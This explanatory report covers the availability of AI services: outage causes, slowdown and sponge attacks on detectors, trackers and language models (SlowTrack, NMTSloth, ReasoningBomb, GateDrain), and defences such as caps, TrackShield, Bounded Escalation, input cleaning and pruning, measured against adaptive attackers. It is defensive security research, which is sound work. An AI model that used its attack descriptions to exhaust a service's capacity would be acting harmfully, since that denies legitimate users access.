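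Fable 5 itself changed in a smaller way during its suspension. Anthropic added a stricter safety filter and acknowledged that the filter would flag more harmless coding and debugging work. When the filter blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8, an older model, answers instead. Programmers may therefore get the older model's answers more often than before, but they know when this happens and can rephrase the request or use another service. Without the notice, they might spend hours looking for a mistake in their own code.

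Users can look for silent changes by regularly sending the same test questions. Small changes are hard to detect because models answer partly at random. If a model normally gets 90% of 200 questions right, the standard error of its score on one run is about 2 percentage points. A score of 88% could easily be due to chance, but 80% almost certainly means something has changed.

### Why the cause still matters

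An operator often has to respond to an outage before knowing its cause. During a Claude outage on 2 March 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026) reported after half an hour that the API was working and the problem was with the website and logins. More than an hour later, engineers found that parts of the API had failed too. During those hours it was clear that users had lost access, but a definition of an availability violation that required an attacker could not have been applied.

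How an outage can be repaired depends on its cause. OpenAI reversed the routing change of July 2026, and after the June 2025 outage it switched off automatic updates on the affected servers. Neither step would stop an attacker who sends requests that require a lot of computation. Blocking the sources of a sudden flood of requests is a sensible response to an attack, but it locks out customers when the flood comes from them retrying their logins. During the Microsoft outage, Anthropic could do little except wait, and no engineering work could have ended the Fable 5 suspension without the government's agreement.

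Spare equipment also protects against some causes better than others. Cronin recommends it for random failures, since all the backups are unlikely to fail at once. If three servers are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, all three are down 0.0001% of the time. The calculation doesn't apply if one faulty update reaches all three, or if an attacker can send each the same harmful request.

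The cause of an outage also affects who should be held liable. An attacker is clearly to blame, but the operator may share the blame, since an external fault usually needs an existing weakness to do harm, as Avižienis and colleagues point out. They also distinguish honest accidents from incompetence, and expect that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide which occurred. A customer who lost a day's work to a configuration mistake may have a stronger claim against the provider than one who lost the same amount of work to a government order.

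Incident reports need to record both the outage and its cause. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a malfunction of about four hours that caused only inconvenience. A list limited to attacks would omit it and make the service look more dependable than it was. But if only the four hours were recorded, other operators wouldn't know whether to check their own software for the same mistake or look for an intruder. Legal reporting duties may also depend on the cause.

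## What protects availability, and at whose expense?

The most dependable protection against slowdown attacks is a limit on the work a system accepts. The limit works even if nobody recognises the attack, but it also cuts off legitimate requests that exceed it. Other defences clean the input or reduce the computation the model needs, but they usually make the model somewhat less accurate.

### Limits before and after the expensive stage

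A limit reduces a stage's work only if it applies before the stage does that work. In their survey, Gu and colleagues call a limit on what enters a resource-intensive stage an admission cap, and a limit on the results that leave it an emission cap.

Suppose an attack makes an object detector propose 10,000 boxes. A program that filters out duplicates before keeping the 300 best boxes may still make almost 50 million comparisons. The 300-box limit is an emission cap, which protects only later stages, such as the tracker. The limit described earlier, which lets only 1,000 boxes enter the filter, is an admission cap and keeps the number of comparisons below 500,000.

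The cap of 300 could also save work if the program stopped once it had kept 300 boxes. It would compare each of them with fewer than 10,000 others, or at most about 3 million comparisons in total. But some widely used software filters all the boxes before it discards those over the cap. So although the cap tested in EVADE left no more than eight reported boxes under attack, that doesn't prove the filter did less work.

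An admission cap can exclude real objects. In the *TrackFlood* tests, one cap brought a detector's running time during an attack to within about 1% of normal, but it admitted only 42% of the boxes found in unaltered images.

When a language model writes text, the two kinds of cap coincide because every output token requires a round of computation. A limit on output tokens doesn't limit the computation needed to read the input, though, so a service needs a separate limit on input length.

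An output limit helps little if it is far above what users need. Gu and colleagues report that, in research on the NMTSloth attack, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a limit of 500–600 tokens, far longer than a typical translation. A tighter limit may cut off a legitimate long answer, and an operator has to set it without knowing how hard the next question will be.

Telling a model to reason briefly doesn't guarantee a maximum length. One such instruction shortened answers by about 48%, but the model may ignore it and an attacker may remove it. CoT-Valve, which adjusts the model's parameters, reduced the average reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum either. Detecting attacks, which a hard limit doesn't require, is also unreliable. ReasoningBomb, an attack on reasoning models, got past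 the detectors in its own tests at least 98.4% of the time.

A timeout limits elapsed time directly, so it also covers delays that don't show up in box or token counts, such as those caused by a throttled chip. But when time runs out, the user gets a partial result or none. For example, one popular package for running YOLO detectors skips the remaining images in the batch.

### TrackShield: on time, but nearly blind

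SlowTrack, the attack on the camera software of self-driving cars, still works if the detector is limited to 500 boxes per frame. If the tracker keeps each object for 30 frames after its last detection, false objects can accumulate to roughly 30 × 500, or 15,000, so the tracker needs its own limits.

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of protection to an object tracker. The tracker matches remembered objects with new boxes in three rounds, and its work grows with the number of possible pairs. A fixed cap limits how many objects and boxes enter each round. The researchers set the caps just above the 99th percentile for ordinary frames, at 24 objects and 20 boxes in the first round, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third. The tracker therefore considers at most 24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 pairs per frame, whatever the attacker does.

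The second part is a monitor that compares the tracker's workload with its recent normal level. After one unusual frame, it limits how many new objects the tracker may add. If three of the last five frames were unusual, it also deletes objects with at least two of three warning signs: being new, having few matches and having low confidence.

These are the results on a Jetson AGX Orin with a deadline of 50 milliseconds:

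| Condition | Objects in memory | Tracking time | Frames that missed the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor only | 365 | 44.2 ms | 100% |
| Attack, fixed caps only | 490 | 12.6 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 0.7% |

The researchers chose a budget of 50 milliseconds because the system could meet it. Even without an attack, the system exceeded the more common budget of 33 milliseconds, so TrackShield would not have made it fast enough by that standard.

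TrackShield also doesn't restore the tracker's accuracy. In a separate test on video with 12,075 correct boxes, the tracker found 8,215 of them without an attack and 3,812 under attack. TrackShield reduced the number of false boxes under attack from 189,508 to 36, but the tracker then found only 28 of the correct ones.

This happens partly because every new object is young and has few matches, so the monitor deletes all of them for as long as it classifies the attack as sustained. The researchers tried a gentler rule, but the tracker still missed more than 95% of the real boxes.

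Gu and colleagues argue that a poor result delivered on time is still useful because it gives a car's other software a chance to respond, whereas a stalled tracker leaves that software acting on old information. This helps if the other software can detect that the tracker has failed. But a tracker that reports almost nothing is hardly usable, so it is still unavailable on the broad reading of availability.

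Without an attack, TrackShield reduced performance slightly, lowering a standard tracking score from 57.6% to 56.5% and making tracking about a millisecond slower. But the defence may have done more harm than the attack on one video, where the attack raised the average number of objects in memory only from 42 to 50 and TrackShield cut it to four.

The caps also protect only the stage where they apply. With a different tracker, which compares objects' appearance as well as their positions, TrackShield reduced tracking time under attack from 26.7 to 10.9 seconds per frame. Nearly all the remaining time went into the appearance comparison, which runs before the caps apply.

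### Bounded Escalation: budgets, reserved places and priority

Shared services can also limit how much each user may ask for. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, tested this against their own attack, in which altered pictures make a small model on a device pass its work to a larger model in the cloud. Their defence, Bounded Escalation, doesn't try to recognise altered pictures. It combines several controls:

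- Each account has a budget. It can save up credit for five cloud requests and earns 0.69 credits a second, which is 1.5 times what an ordinary user needs.
- The server can hold 64 requests. Users who haven't proved their identity can't add one when 32 or more are already there.
- Requests from authenticated users go first, although the server finishes any job it has already started.
- An optional shared limit allows all unauthenticated users together an initial 20 requests and 14.95 a second after that.

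Per-account budgets fail against an attacker who opens many accounts. In the tests, attackers sent 25 requests a second to the cloud. If 25 accounts share that load, each sends one request a second and exceeds its budget. An attacker with 250 accounts can send the same load with each account making only one request every ten seconds, well within its budget.

The table shows the results with 250 attacking accounts. The response times are those of the slowest 1% of accepted requests from legitimate users.

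| Defence | Authenticated users | All legitimate users | Legitimate unauthenticated requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Account budgets only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without the shared limit | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with the shared limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

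Priority alone protects authenticated users by making unauthenticated ones wait. In a second set of simulations, the slowest 1% of unauthenticated users' accepted requests took about 6.2 seconds with priority alone, compared with 1.7 seconds without a defence. The shared limit removes the long waits but rejects about half of the legitimate unauthenticated requests.

The 13 legitimate unauthenticated users together send about 6 requests a second to the cloud and the attackers send 25, for a total of about 31. The shared limit accepts about 15 of these. Because the limit doesn't distinguish between the two groups, it rejects about 52% of the requests from each.

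A rejected user still gets the small model's answer, which is less accurate. Gu and colleagues estimate that overall accuracy for legitimate users falls from 89.7% to 85.5%. About half of these users are unauthenticated, and they get nearly all the rejections, so accuracy for them falls by roughly eight points.

An operator can raise the shared limit to 32 requests a second, which reduces the rejections to about 3%, but the slowest responses then take about 1.5 seconds again. At the original setting, a simpler system with only the shared limit did almost as well overall. The other controls mainly matter when the limit is high, because they keep authenticated users' requests fast.

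Even without an attack, Bounded Escalation shifts delay from authenticated users to unauthenticated ones. The slowest 1% of requests took 91 milliseconds instead of 166 for authenticated users, but 260 for unauthenticated ones. All these results come from a simulated server that handles one request at a time, with measured processing times but no network delay. A server that processes requests in batches might behave differently.

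### Cleaning inputs and pruning models

An operator can also try to remove the attack from a picture before the model sees it. Slight compression or resizing may destroy the attacker's faint pattern but leave the objects recognisable. Gu and colleagues report in their survey that, under attack, random resizing cut the time a YOLOv5 detector spent filtering boxes by about 90%. DefQ used a form of image compression to counter DeepSloth, after which at least 85% of pictures could again leave the network early.

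Training can also make a model harder to slow down. One multi-exit language model normally stopped well before its last layer, but an attack kept it running until layer 11.5 on average. Further training on altered sentences lowered that average to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than on ordinary text. The training also reduced accuracy on ordinary text by 8 to 18 percentage points, which affects every user.

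Sponge poisoning has to be repaired in the model because the inputs are ordinary. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues, 2025) tests pruning, which removes the less important parts of a trained model. Developers already prune models to fit them onto small devices. Pruning takes place after training, so a customer can do it without trusting the company that trained the model, and it avoids the full retraining that Cinà and colleagues found necessary.

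One study tested models that recognise activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors, and pruned them by removing 10–50% of either their individual parameters or their neurons. Removing 10% of the neurons clearly reduced energy use and running time at similar accuracy. Heavier pruning lowered accuracy, especially when it removed neurons. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, pruning reduced the energy overhead of the attack from about 4 times to about 1.3 times.

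These figures need confirmation on real devices. Hasan and colleagues ran the models on a desktop computer with a graphics processor, and some energy readings were zero because the models used too little energy for the software to measure. Setting individual parameters to zero doesn't normally reduce the work such a processor does, so it isn't clear where all the savings came from.

### Which defences faced an attacker who adapts?

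A defence that stops a known attack may fail once the attacker knows about the defence. The survey's summary says that none of the defences it reviews had been tested against an adaptive latency attacker, but the GateDrain study it cites includes two such tests.

One study tested twelve ways of cleaning images, including compression, blurring and random resizing. The original attack made the small model pass 99.9% of images to the cloud. The most effective cleaning method, strong JPEG compression, reduced this to 85.6%. The researchers then included the cleaning step in the calculation that produces the attack. For random methods, they averaged over several random versions, and for methods that can't be differentiated, such as compression, they used an approximation. The revised attack made the small model pass at least 99.8% of images to the cloud with every cleaning method.

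Cleaning also did harm when there was no attack. The strongest methods lowered the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 points. They also added some of the load they were meant to prevent. They raised the share of ordinary pictures sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 percentage points, because degraded pictures made the model less confident.

In the other test, of Bounded Escalation with the shared limit, the attackers used up to 2,500 accounts, kept each account close to its budget, or sent requests in bursts. The slowest 1% of authenticated users' requests still took less than 90 milliseconds. But in the tests at full attack volume, the system rejected between 20% and 52% of legitimate unauthenticated requests. The researchers didn't test an attacker who optimises pictures, accounts and timing together.

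TrackShield has not been tested against an adaptive attacker, since its test images were made to slow an undefended tracker. Its limit of 564 pairs would still hold against one, but the attacker could target the steps outside the limit or try to avoid triggering the monitor. Researchers also have not tested pruning against an attacker who expects it. In a longer chain of stages, an attacker may also be able to stay just below every cap and still make the whole system late.

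### Whose availability?

Caps and budgets keep a service timely for most users by denying complete answers to some. A token limit mainly affects people with long or difficult questions. TrackShield sets its caps from ordinary frames, so they are most likely to exclude real people when a street is unusually crowded. Bounded Escalation's shared limit affects people without accounts. An attacker can also exploit a limit, for instance by using up a shared allowance so that the service refuses other people's requests.

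A claim that a defence "preserves availability" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom and by what deadline. In the GateDrain tests, when a legitimate unauthenticated user's request needs the cloud model, it has about a 29% chance of getting the cloud's answer within half a second without a defence. The shared limit raises that to about 48%, so a user with that deadline is better off despite the rejections. If the user can wait two seconds, however, about 98% of such requests succeed without the defence and still only 48% with it.

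Authorization doesn't settle who should lose access. A public service may authorize everyone, including people who haven't proved their identity. If it rejects an anonymous user's request in order to protect customers with accounts, that user loses availability under both NIST's definition and ISO/IEC's. The rejection may be justified if the operator promised anonymous users only leftover capacity, but it still makes their access worse.

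Operators should report results separately for each group of users, including the share of requests that received a complete answer on time. An average over accepted requests leaves out people whose requests the system rejected.

### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems, SP 800-53, covers these defences in general terms. Control SC-5 requires an organisation to list the types of denial of service that concern it and to protect against them or limit their effects. Control SC-6 covers allocating resources by priority, quota or other means. Bounded Escalation uses both priority and quotas. NIST includes SC-5 in its standard control sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but SC-6 is in none of them, so an agency must choose to add it. Neither control specifies which users should get priority.

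NIST is adapting these controls to AI. In August 2025, it published a concept paper on control overlays, which are sets of SP 800-53 controls selected and adjusted for particular uses, such as generative assistants, predictive models and agents. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework already includes maintaining enough capacity to ensure availability. Capacity planning for a model also has to allow for a few requests that each need far more computation than usual.

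Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It doesn't name availability as a separate requirement. The robustness rules cover errors and faults, and mention backup and fail-safe plans. They can therefore apply to outages that no attacker caused. The cybersecurity rules require resilience against unauthorized attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance.

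The article's list of attacks specific to AI includes data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. A sponge example that leaves the answer unchanged isn't designed to make the model err. But the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so the general requirement should cover an attack that delays answers until they are useless, though it is less likely to cover one that only raises the electricity bill.

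These duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to apply most rules for high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.
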